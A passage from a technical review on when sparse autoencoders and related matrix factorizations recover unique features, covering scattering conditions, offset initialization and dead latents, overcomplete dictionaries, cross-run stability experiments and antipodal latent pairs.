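Requiring this for every $w$ has a geometric meaning. When $F$ is positive definite, it requires the convex hull of the centered sources to contain the ellipsoid

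$$E = \{v : v^\top F^{-1} v = 1\}.$$

Since $F_{jj} = \ell_j^2$, the ellipsoid touches each plane on which a source is at its minimum. Dorrell and colleagues call the sources *tightly scattered* if the sources' convex hull contains $E$ and touches it only where the tangent plane is perpendicular to an axis. They prove that the optimal autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if the sources are tightly scattered. They describe this as the first necessary and sufficient identifiability result for a form of semi-NMF.

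The proof uses the fact that the cost is a convex function of the inner products $Z^\top Z$ when there are at least as many latents as data points. Blending a small amount of any other solution into the separated one amounts to adding small latents. If no such latent lowers the cost, convexity implies that the other solution is no better. The separated solution needs only one latent per source, so it remains optimal with fewer latents. Conversely, if the hull leaves out part of the ellipsoid, some mixed latent lowers the cost.

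The "only if" is slightly too strong for the rule about contact points. Suppose $F$ is the identity matrix for two sources, so $E$ is the unit circle, and the hull has one slanted edge that touches it, along $\bar s_1 + \bar s_2 = -\sqrt{2}$. The sources are then not tightly scattered, but the optimum still separates them. This is because all optimal solutions share the same matrix of encoder inner products, which here is diagonal in the sources. A latent proportional to $\bar s_1 + \bar s_2$ would add an off-diagonal entry that no other latent with zero net cost could cancel. Containment of the ellipsoid is necessary without exception.

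### Why the angle between directions matters

The scattering conditions from earlier sections depend only on the codes, but $F$ also depends on the angles between the true directions. If two directions point partly the same way, a latent that represents both sources can reduce decoder weight. If they point partly in opposite directions, a latent that increases with one source and decreases with the other can do the same. Whether this reduction outweighs the latent's disadvantages depends on which combinations of values occur.

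Consider two independent features, each equal to 1 on 10 percent of inputs and 0 otherwise, with unit-length directions whose cosine is $g$. Both distances $\ell_j$ are 0.1. For a very small $\lambda$, the off-diagonal entry of $F$ is about $0.1g$. Taking $w = (1, 1)$, the test becomes

$$0.04 \ge 0.02 + 0.2g.$$

Orthogonal directions pass this test and the tests for all other $w$. At $g = 0.5$ the right side is 0.12, so the optimum mixes the features, although the best mixed solution lowers the objective by only about 2 percent. At $g = -0.5$ the features stay separate. In this case $F$ is no longer positive definite and $E$ is not an ellipsoid, but the test for each $w$ still works.

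An obtuse angle can also separate features that orthogonal directions would mix. Suppose two features never occur together, each is present on 30 percent of inputs, and neither is present on the remaining 40 percent. The data are then three points: $d_1$, $d_2$ and zero. Placing the offset at zero requires two latents. Moving it toward the other two points shortens their directions but requires a third latent for "neither". For small $\lambda$, the cost of giving each point its own latent is proportional to

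$$\sqrt{0.3}\,\|d_1 - b\| + \sqrt{0.3}\,\|d_2 - b\| + \sqrt{0.4}\,\|b\|.$$

With orthogonal directions, this quantity falls from 1.095 at $b = (0, 0)$ to 1.081 at $b = (0.1, 0.1)$, so the origin moves and the new latent depends on both features. When the cosine between the directions is $-0.5$, the pulls toward $d_1$ and $d_2$ partly cancel, and the origin stays at zero.

With an L1 penalty, the comparison is the same except that 0.3 and 0.4 replace their square roots. In the orthogonal case, the combined pull of the two features is 0.42, which is greater than 0.40, so minimizing L1 also moves the origin away from the point where both features are absent. Minimizing L0 does not move it, because the third latent would raise the average number of active latents from 0.6 to 1.

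Dorrell and colleagues confirmed both effects numerically. In one data set, orthogonal directions led to separate latents and an obtuse angle led to mixing. In another, orthogonal directions led to mixing and an acute angle led to separation. The signs differ from those in the examples above because different corners of the rectangle of possible values are empty. Dorrell and colleagues also extended the theorem to imperfect reconstruction. In one of their examples, the optimum separated sources under weaker regularization but mixed them under stronger regularization.

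### How this model differs from a sparse autoencoder

The theorem does not directly apply to SAEs, in part because an L2 penalty does not promote sparsity. Two coefficients of 0.5 have a lower L2 penalty than a single coefficient of 1, the same L1 penalty, and a higher L0 penalty.

The encoder also affects when a latent can be zero. In the model of Dorrell and colleagues, every latent is a linear function of the input plus a constant and has to be nonnegative on all the data, so it can be zero only on the boundary of the data's convex hull. A ReLU latent in an SAE can be zero on a whole half-space, so it can be off for most inputs, including those inside the hull.

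The theorem also assumes that there are fewer sources than dimensions and that the sources have independent directions. A linear encoder can then recover each source exactly, which is impossible when the sources outnumber the dimensions and vary freely. Dorrell and colleagues show that a ReLU autoencoder with a modified L1 penalty is convex in the same sense, but again only with at least as many latents as data points. The SAEs that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained don't meet this condition, since they had at most 131,072 latents and were trained on 8 billion data points.

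The best origin and the best dictionary still depend on each other in an SAE. The SAE's loss may therefore favor an offset other than the point where every true feature is absent, even with perfect optimization.

### How researchers set the offset

Most SAEs use the decoder's offset in the encoder too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) subtract the offset $b$ from the input and add it back to the output, and report that the biases were quite important to performance in toy models. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same form and interprets the decoder bias as the center of the decomposition. The encoder in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), however, has only its own bias and does not subtract the decoder's offset.

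Sharing the offset does not change which functions an SAE can represent, because

$$W(x - b) + c = Wx + (c - Wb).$$

*Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, trains them in the shared form and then folds the subtraction into the encoder's bias. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) similarly remarks that an autoencoder can recover sparse codes from data with a fixed offset if and only if it can recover them from data without one. The two forms can still train differently, since changing a shared offset also changes every pre-activation.

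The starting value of the offset varies between implementations. *Gemma Scope* starts both biases at zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* starts the offset at the geometric median of a sample, the point with the smallest average distance to the sampled data, and credits Bricken and colleagues for this choice. Other researchers subtract the mean from the data before training.

If a single feature is 1 on 10 percent of inputs and 0 on the rest, the mean lies at $0.1d$ and the geometric median at zero. If the offset stayed at the mean, the other 90 percent of inputs would need a coefficient of $-0.1$, but the latent cannot be negative. The median is the better guess for one rare feature. Its advantage is less clear for a language model, where nearly every input has some active features, so few vectors lie near the point where all features are absent.

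Training can correct a poor starting value, though the L1 penalty introduces a small error of its own. For a feature that is 1 on a fraction $p$ of inputs, moving the offset slightly toward $d$ reduces the coefficient needed when the feature is present. With the loss $\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, the best offset is

$$b = \frac{p\lambda}{2(1-p)}\,d,$$

which is about $0.006d$ for $p = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

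A poor starting value can do more damage by preventing latents from training at all. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split each initial pre-activation into a constant and a part that varies with the input:

$$w_i^\top x = w_i^\top \mu + w_i^\top (x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation vector and all biases start at zero. If $\mu$ is large, the constant dominates. Latents whose encoder weights point away from the mean are off on every input and receive no gradient, while latents that point toward the mean are nearly always on.

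Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. For random initial weights, they estimate the share of latents whose pre-activation is never positive as $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. This share is almost zero for $\gamma = 1$ and 39 percent for $\gamma = 15$, which is roughly the $\gamma$ of AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. TopK also eliminates latents that never rank among the $k$ largest. With 64 of 8,192 latents active per input, they approximate the total share of latents that are never active as 98 percent for $\gamma = 15$.

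Real activations are not exactly Gaussian, but $\gamma$ still correlated strongly with the initial share of dead latents across 454 combinations of models and layers. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents that are never positive and 0.89 for TopK. Dead latents with permanently negative pre-activations can recover only as the offset approaches the mean. On synthetic data with a high $\gamma$, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps.

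Subtracting the mean beforehand reduced the initial share of dead latents from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3, and from 83 percent to near zero on the protein model ESM3. Centering also changed what the SAEs learned. On ESM3, a centered SAE recovered more biological concepts than an uncentered one with four times as many latents.

Centering does not change the set of possible factorizations, because an offset $b$ for the centered data is the same as an offset $b + \mu$ for the original data. The improvement must therefore come from optimization. It also depends on the model. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model in their main comparison, so the offset's starting value may matter much less for those models.

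## Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

The uniqueness theorems so far require linearly independent directions, so they cover at most $d$ latents, but most SAEs have several times that many. With so many latents, an activation vector has many exact codes even when the dictionary and offset are fixed, so sparsity is needed to select one.

### Codes that differ by a null vector

When $m > d$, there are nonzero vectors $v$ with $Dv = 0$. They form the null space of $D$, which has at least $m - d$ dimensions. Adding one of them to a code does not change the reconstruction:

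$$D(z + v) = Dz.$$

A dictionary with 3,072 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small has at least 2,304 such degrees of freedom for every token.

Three directions in the plane at 120 degrees to one another give a small example:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The three directions sum to zero, so the codes $(a, b, c)$ and $(a+t, b+t, c+t)$ reconstruct the same vector for every $t$. Nonnegativity requires $t \ge -\min(a, b, c)$ but sets no upper limit. For example, $(2, 0, 1)$, $(3, 1, 2)$ and $(102, 100, 101)$ are all nonnegative and reconstruct the same vector.

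In this case, sparsity determines the code uniquely. L1 equals $a + b + c + 3t$, so it is lowest at the smallest allowed $t$, where at least one latent is zero. All three latents are active at every larger $t$, so L0 is also lowest at the smallest $t$.

Allowing negative entries can make a vector's sparsest code sparser. The sparsest nonnegative code for $d_1 + d_2$ is $(1, 1, 0)$, but $d_1 + d_2 = -d_3$, so the signed code $(0, 0, -1)$ needs only one latent.

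Nonnegativity does not limit $t$ from above because every entry of the null vector $(1, 1, 1)$ is positive. If all directions lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, every nonzero null vector has entries of both signs, and nonnegativity limits $t$ in both directions. For example, the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0, 1)$ have the null vector $(0.8, -1, 0.6)$. The point $(1, 0)$ is on the edge of their cone, and its only nonnegative code is $(1, 0, 0)$. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that, for large random matrices of zeros and ones, a sparse nonnegative code is very likely to be the only nonnegative code of its vector, even if its number of active latents grows in proportion to the dimension. SAE directions have entries of both signs, so this guarantee does not cover them.

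### What sparsity has to supply

For a fixed dictionary $D$, the classical uniqueness condition uses the *spark* of $D$, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. According to a theorem in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010), a code with fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(D)/2$ nonzero coefficients is the unique sparsest code of its vector. If a vector had two such codes, their difference would be a nonzero vector in the null space of $D$ with fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(D)$ nonzero entries, which contradicts the definition of the spark.

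If every set of $d$ directions is linearly independent, the spark is $d + 1$. In 768 dimensions, any code with up to 384 active latents would then be the unique sparsest one, and SAEs use far fewer. However, the theorem applies to exact reconstruction, and SAEs reconstruct only approximately. Two directions one degree apart are linearly independent, but swapping one for the other changes the reconstruction so little that an SAE may use either.

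Conditions based on how close the directions are to linear dependence are harder to meet. *New and Improved Conditions for Uniqueness of Sparsest Solutions* (2012) lists several, including one based on mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between two directions. Under this condition, a code is the unique sparsest one if it has fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ active latents. But any 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.031, so the condition can guarantee uniqueness only for codes with at most 16 active latents.

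L1 can select a code where L0 leaves a tie. A nonnegative code is the only one with the least L1 exactly when its active directions are linearly independent and some vector $y$ satisfies

$$y^\top d_i = 1 \text{ for active latents}, \qquad y^\top d_i < 1 \text{ for inactive latents}.$$

*Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least $\ell_1$-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013) derives a necessary and sufficient condition from linear programming. One direction of the argument is short. For any other nonnegative code $z'$ of the same vector,

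$$\sum_i z_i' \ \ge\ \sum_i z_i'\, y^\top d_i \ =\ y^\top D z' \ =\ y^\top D z \ =\ \sum_i z_i.$$

In the earlier example, the vector $(2, 1)$ has the code $(1.25, 1.25, 0)$ with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, -1)$. The vector $y = (1, 0.5)$ meets the condition for this code, since its product with the third direction is $-0.5$, so no other nonnegative code for $(2, 1)$ has an L1 norm as low.

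Learning the dictionary adds a difficulty when $m > d$. The rows of $Z$ can then span a larger space than the rows of $X$, so two exact factorizations need not be related by a mixing matrix.

Suppose the data cover every angle in the plane. Three directions 120 degrees apart fit all the data with at most two active latents per input, and so does any rotation of them. Each rotated dictionary has unique sparse codes, but rotating the dictionary leaves L0 unchanged for nearly every input, and if the data are spread evenly, it leaves the average L1 unchanged too. If all the data lay on three rays, a limit of one active latent would determine the dictionary. Theorems about learned dictionaries therefore need assumptions about which supports occur in the data.

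### A theorem about pairs of autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues first prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Their proof places four directions in one plane, so two different pairs of latents can rebuild the same vectors. They allow negative coefficients, but requiring nonnegative ones does not remove the ambiguity. For the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and the unit vectors along $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, the vector $(1, 1)$ has a nonnegative code using either the first two directions or the last two. The construction is extreme because all the directions lie in a subspace of $k$ dimensions, where a limit of $k$ active latents does not restrict the reconstruction.

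Their positive result compares two SAEs trained on the same distribution, each with $k$ active latents per input. It makes the following assumptions about both:

- **Dictionary.** Let $S$ be the union of the supports of any two inputs, and let $D_S$ contain the corresponding directions. For some $\delta < 1$ and every vector $v$, $(1-\delta)\|v\|^2 \le \|D_S v\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|v\|^2$. This is a restricted isometry property, limited to supports that occur.
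- **Supports.** For every latent, there are two inputs whose supports share that latent and no other. Any two latents also occur in supports that do not overlap.
- **Coefficients.** The codes on each support vary in all $k$ dimensions.
- **Encoder.** The codes are least-squares optimal on their supports and reconstruct every input to within a small error $\epsilon$. The data are bounded.

The two dictionaries then agree up to a signed permutation, which reorders the latents and may flip their signs, and up to an error that goes to zero with $\epsilon$. The same permutation aligns the codes.

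The proof recovers a direction by intersecting subspaces. Inputs that share a support lie close to the $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by their active directions. If the second SAE also reconstructs those inputs well, one of its supports must span nearly the same subspace. If two supports share only latent $i$, their subspaces intersect in the line through $d_i$, so the matching subspaces in the second SAE must intersect in nearly the same line.

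Nelson and colleagues formalized the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra. In the process, they found that their original assumption about the coefficients was too weak. The list above includes the corrected version. They also found that the bounds hold without least-squares optimality or the condition on non-overlapping supports. The Lean proof does not cover the step that derives suitable batches of codes from the corrected assumption.

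Trained SAEs are far from meeting the error requirement. In the experiments of Nelson and colleagues, where $k = 40$ and activation vectors have length one, their formula allows an error of at most about 0.007 on any input. Their lowest mean squared error on Pythia-160M is 0.148, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.38. The theorem identifies properties that should help two runs agree, but it does not guarantee agreement at the error levels SAEs reach.

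### The sign in the conclusion

A line through $d_i$ also contains $-d_i$, so a proof that works with subspaces cannot determine the sign.

Nonnegative codes rule out sign flips between matched latents, except for latents that are nearly always off. Suppose the theorem matches latent $i$ of one SAE to latent $j$ of the other with opposite signs. If the codes agree to within $\epsilon_z$, then $|z_i + z_j'| \le \epsilon_z$. Both coefficients are nonnegative, so neither can exceed $\epsilon_z$ on any input. The formal theorem has no learned offset, however, so it does not address the sign flips that a change of origin allows.

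Nonnegativity can also make the assumption about the dictionary harder to satisfy. The assumption implies that no two directions have an absolute cosine above $\delta$, which rules out nearly opposite directions. But an SAE with nonnegative codes may need such pairs to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

### Changes to training

Nelson and colleagues change the standard TopK SAE in three ways. They use AbsTopK, the signed version of TopK, and an encoder with five refinement steps. They also add a penalty on the dictionary,

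$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i}(\lambda_i - 1)^2,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $D_S^\top D_S$ and $S$ contains the $2k$ latents with the largest pre-activations in absolute value. The penalty is zero when these directions are orthonormal.

The table shows their results for dictionaries of 4,096 latents with $k = 40$. To compare two runs, they paired the latents one to one by the similarity of their directions. The direction score is the average absolute cosine between paired directions. For the same input, the support score is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

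| SAE | Squared error, Pythia | Directions, Pythia | Supports, Pythia | Directions, DINOv2 | Supports, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and refinement steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On Pythia, the whole improvement comes from signed codes, and adding the penalty makes the supports less consistent. The penalty did help when Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoder and computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy sparse coding algorithm. In that setting it raised the support score on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472. A low penalty does not establish the theorem's assumption, because the penalty is an average. If one combination of 80 directions summed exactly to zero, it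 would add only 0.0125 to the penalty, which was 0.114 on Pythia.

On synthetic data with independent random directions, replacing TopK with AbsTopK raised the direction score from 0.606 to 0.935. This comparison favors AbsTopK because about half of the true coefficients were negative. A nonnegative SAE would need two latents for each true direction, but the TopK SAE had no more latents than there were true directions.

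### A training method with a recovery guarantee

The theorem of Nelson and colleagues compares solutions that already fit well, but does not show that training reaches them. Chen and colleagues analyze the training itself. They add four conditions to their model of sparse nonnegative codes:

- Each input has at most a small, constant number of features.
- A feature's coefficient is, on average, not too small when the feature is present.
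- On the inputs where one feature is present, any other feature is present on a share far below $1/\sqrt{m}$.
- The directions are nearly orthogonal.

Under these conditions, they prove that a smallest set of directions exists and is nearly unique up to order and positive scale. Any other factorization that meets the conditions must have the same directions or split some of them into several parts. The conditions seem to rule out such splitting. If the parts were active together, they would violate the limit on co-occurrence. If they were active on different inputs, they would point in nearly the same direction and so would not be close to orthogonal.

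The limit on co-occurrence is strict. For 16,384 features, $1/\sqrt{m}$ is 0.8 percent, and many words and topics in ordinary text occur together more often than that. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{m}$.

Their algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation, controls sparsity by adjusting the encoder biases instead of using an L1 penalty or a TopK limit. It divides the latents into groups and gives each group a target for how often its latents are active, by default from 10 percent down to 0.1 percent of inputs. An optimizer trains the other parameters to reduce the reconstruction error. Every 50 steps, the algorithm lowers the bias of each latent that is active more often than its target and raises the bias of latents that are almost never active.

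The recovery theorem covers a simplified version with a single group, a fixed bias and directions drawn from a Gaussian distribution. With high probability, after a constant number of steps, every true direction has at least one latent whose weight vector is almost parallel to it. The proof makes the SAE's output infinitesimally small, so each latent trains independently. Latents therefore cannot divide the features among themselves, and the theorem needs a very wide SAE so that some latent starts close enough to each feature. For 256 features with three equally strong features per input, the asymptotic formula, taken literally, would require over a million latents. The simulation above used 2,048, and Chen and colleagues note that ordinary training, in which latents interact, needs far fewer latents than their theorem requires.

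### How far separate runs agree

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that SAE training was robust across two random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared individual latents and found much less agreement.

The SAEs were trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and 8 billion tokens. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing, matched the latents of two runs by their decoder directions and separately by their encoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

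By this definition, two runs shared 42 percent of their latents. With nine runs, about 35 percent of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30 percent. Agreement between runs fell with more latents or a larger $k$, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

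Shared latents tended to be easier to interpret, but some unshared ones also had good explanations. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. They compared other kinds of SAE in the same way:

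| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

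L1's advantage may come partly from its worse fit, as with semi-NMF on DINOv2. But fit cannot explain all of it, because TopK with 80 active latents and JumpReLU with 93 explain the same share of the variance, yet TopK has three times as many unstable latents. L1 may be stable because its penalty can favor one code over another with equally many active latents, while a TopK limit allows them all. The decline in stability as $k$ grows also fits the theory, because codes with more active latents are less likely to be unique.

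Chen and colleagues also found L1 more consistent than TopK, using three runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B with about 66,000 latents each. Group Bias Adaptation was more consistent than TopK but less consistent than L1 in three of four comparisons. The comparisons included only the latents with the strongest or most distinctive activations, at most 0.3 percent of the total.

The matching algorithm makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a partner, and they found nearly the same set of matched latents with one-to-one matching. Paulo and Belrose also report essentially the same proportion of matched latents with either method.

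The threshold of 0.7 matters more, because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are orthogonal, a shear that replaces $d_2$ with $d_2 - d_1$ leaves a cosine of 0.707 between the old and new directions, which would count as a match. The share of matched latents can therefore exceed the share that two runs agree on exactly.

### Non-unique solutions and failed training

Two runs can disagree because several dictionaries minimize the loss equally well, or because training ended at different solutions that don't minimize it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of a nonconvex loss. Gerasimov and colleagues think the SAEs often find the same subspace but choose different directions within it, as in the example of rotated directions in the plane.

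In the GPT-2 experiment, more training did not remove the disagreement. The unstable share leveled off near 8 percent at 10 billion tokens, so insufficient training is an unlikely explanation. However, permanent local optima would also produce a plateau.

The evidence for shared subspaces is suggestive. The unstable directions had an effective rank (a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies) of 59 to 65 percent of the full dimension, compared with about 80 percent for stable directions. The main subspace of the unstable directions in one run also approximated those in other runs well. However, 59 percent of 768 dimensions is about 450, and even a random subspace of that size captures over half of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap is expected by chance.

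Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data in 32 dimensions with 80 generic directions and 20 directions in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight of these directions. TopK SAEs with $k = 8$ recovered the generic directions in nearly every run, but a direction in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

This experiment reproduces the pattern seen in GPT-2, but it does not demonstrate true non-uniqueness. The true dictionary fits every input exactly with eight latents. Some inputs contain seven generic directions and one from the plane, and a dictionary that lacked this last direction would generally need two latents to replace it, or nine in total. The data therefore distinguish the 20 directions if the codes are ideal. The failure to recover them must come from the encoder or the optimization, which work poorly when directions are close together.

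On real activations, many dictionaries may have nearly the same loss. Gerasimov and colleagues set the coefficients of randomly chosen latents to zero. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often, but removing the unstable latents reduced the explained variance much less. Errors in these latents have little effect on the loss, so training does little to determine which version of them is learned.

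An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues also supports this explanation. They pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the directions that reappeared most often to initialize a new SAE. After brief tuning, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable latents. This shows that good solutions with more repeatable directions exist, but ordinary training does not find them. The tuning also moved some latents toward directions that reappear less often, which suggests that some of the less repeatable directions give a slightly lower reconstruction loss.

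## Signed variables and antipodal pairs of latents

An overcomplete dictionary has room for a direction and its exact opposite, and an SAE with nonnegative codes often needs both. Suppose that a quantity $s$, such as how positive or negative a text is, moves the activation vector along a unit direction $d$. If the offset marks the point where $s = 0$, a latent with direction $d$ can rebuild only the positive values. A second latent with direction $-d$ rebuilds the negative ones:

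$$s\,d = z_+\,d + z_-\,(-d), \qquad z_+ = \max(s, 0), \quad z_- = \max(-s, 0).$$

Two latents with nearly opposite directions form an *antipodal pair*.

The two directions sum to zero, so with nonnegativity alone, both coefficients could rise by the same amount without changing the reconstruction. Sparsity prevents this, because raising both by $t$ adds $2t$ to L1 and increases L0 from 1 to 2.

The encoder can also keep the two latents apart. Suppose its rows for the pair are $w$ and $-w$, with biases $c_1$ and $c_2$ that already include the offset. Both pre-activations are positive only when

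$$-c_1 < w^\top x < c_2.$$

If both biases are negative, no input satisfies this, so at most one latent of the pair is active.

### When one latent is enough

If $s$ never falls below $-M$, shifting the offset by $-Md$ from the point where $s = 0$ lets a single latent with coefficient $s + M$ represent every value. But this latent is active on nearly every input. Whether a second latent is worthwhile depends on how training penalizes the codes.

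Write the variable as $I \ge 0$, with its minimum at zero, and let $q$ be the share of inputs on which $I = 0$. If the offset sits at $I = b$, one latent needs the coefficient $I - b$ for values above $b$, and the other needs $b - I$ for values below it. With directions of length one and an exact fit, the average L1 is

$$\langle |I - b| \rangle.$$

The median minimizes this quantity. If $q > 1/2$, the median is zero, so no value lies below the offset and one latent is enough. Moving the offset up from zero by a small amount $t$ lowers L1 by $t$ on the share $1 - q$ of inputs and raises it by $t$ on the share $q$, so it lowers L1 overall only if $q < 1/2$.

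In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives the same threshold for the idealized problem without an encoder, in the limit of a small penalty. Dorrell also shows that two latents are always enough for a single variable, even one with a cluster of very large values. Only two directions lead away from a point on a line, so a third latent would duplicate one of the others. In a simulation with ten latents, gradient descent left all but two at zero, and their codes matched the predictions. The simulations also confirmed that one latent is enough when more than half of the data lie at the minimum. In this one-dimensional case a ReLU encoder can compute the best codes exactly, so the result also holds for an ordinary SAE.

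A finite penalty gives the same threshold for a feature that is 1 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 otherwise. As shown earlier, the best offset under the loss $\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$ is $\frac{p\lambda}{2(1-p)}\,d$, so the reconstruction is off by that amount on inputs where the feature is 0. A second latent lowers the loss only if this error exceeds $\lambda/2$, that is, when $p > 1/2$.

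Dorrell and colleagues derive a different threshold for an L2 cost. Their question came from neuroscience. Some cells in the retina respond to increases in light and others to decreases, whereas many variables in the brain have only one kind of cell. Their cost is the average of $\|z\|^2$ plus $\lambda$ times the squared weights that read the variable out of the code. A single latent $z = \alpha I$ needs a weight of $1/\alpha$, so it costs

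$$\alpha^2 \langle I^2 \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha^2},$$

which is $2\sqrt{\lambda \langle I^2 \rangle}$ at the best $\alpha$. With the offset at $b$, each latent has a cost of this form. Divided by $2\sqrt{\lambda}$, the total is

$$\sqrt{\langle \max(I - b, 0)^2 \rangle} + \sqrt{\langle \max(b - I, 0)^2 \rangle}.$$

For a very small $b$, the second term is $b\sqrt{q}$, and the first term falls by about $b\,\langle I \rangle / \sqrt{\langle I^2 \rangle}$. One latent is therefore best when

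$$q > \frac{\langle I \rangle^2}{\langle I^2 \rangle}.$$

Both the L1 penalty and this one are convex in $b$, so if a small shift does not help, a larger one will not either.

The right side of the condition equals $(1 - q)/(1 + c^2)$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the nonzero values divided by their mean. If all nonzero values are equal, $c$ is zero and the threshold is $1/2$, as with L1. More varied values lower the threshold. For example, if the nonzero values follow an exponential distribution, $c = 1$ and one latent is enough once the variable is zero on a third of inputs. As Dorrell and colleagues added zeros to the data in simulations, the range of the "decrease" neuron shrank, and the neuron disappeared at the predicted threshold.

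An L0 penalty gives yet another rule. For an exact fit, the average L0 is the share of inputs on which $I$ differs from $b$, so the best offset is the most common value. The three penalties can disagree about how many latents a variable needs:

| Distribution of the variable | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, on 20% of inputs each | tie | two | two |
| 0 on 30%, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on 17.5% each | one | two | two |
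| 0 on 40%, 1 on 50%, 10 on 10% | two | two | one |
| 0 on 60%, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on 10% each | one | one | one |

In the third row, the rare value of 10 makes $\langle I^2 \rangle$ large, so the L2 rule selects one latent with zeros on as few as 21 percent of inputs. The L1 rule depends only on the median's position, so it would be the same if the rare value were 1,000.

Dorrell shows that the median rule extends to several variables, where the best offset is the geometric median in the limit of a small L1 penalty and unlimited latents. In one test, 30 latents were fitted to points in the plane arranged in a cross, which represents two signed variables that are never nonzero together. The offset settled at the center, and only four latents became active, one for each arm.

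### Dense latents in language models

Trained SAEs contain many such pairs. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which they define as those active on more than 10 percent of tokens. These latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and some researchers have tried to remove them with extra penalties. Sun and colleagues examined the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which use JumpReLU, and also trained TopK SAEs on a billion tokens of web text.

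They gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score based on both halves of the SAE:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\ \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $w_i$ is the encoder row and $d_i$ the decoder direction. A score near 1 means that some other latent has nearly opposite weights in both places. Two near-duplicates would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues report that they did not find any.

Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30 percent of tokens. Neither cosine can exceed 1 in magnitude, so at a score of 0.9 the encoder rows and the decoder directions are both within 26 degrees of exactly opposite. The score rose with activation frequency for both JumpReLU and TopK, in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

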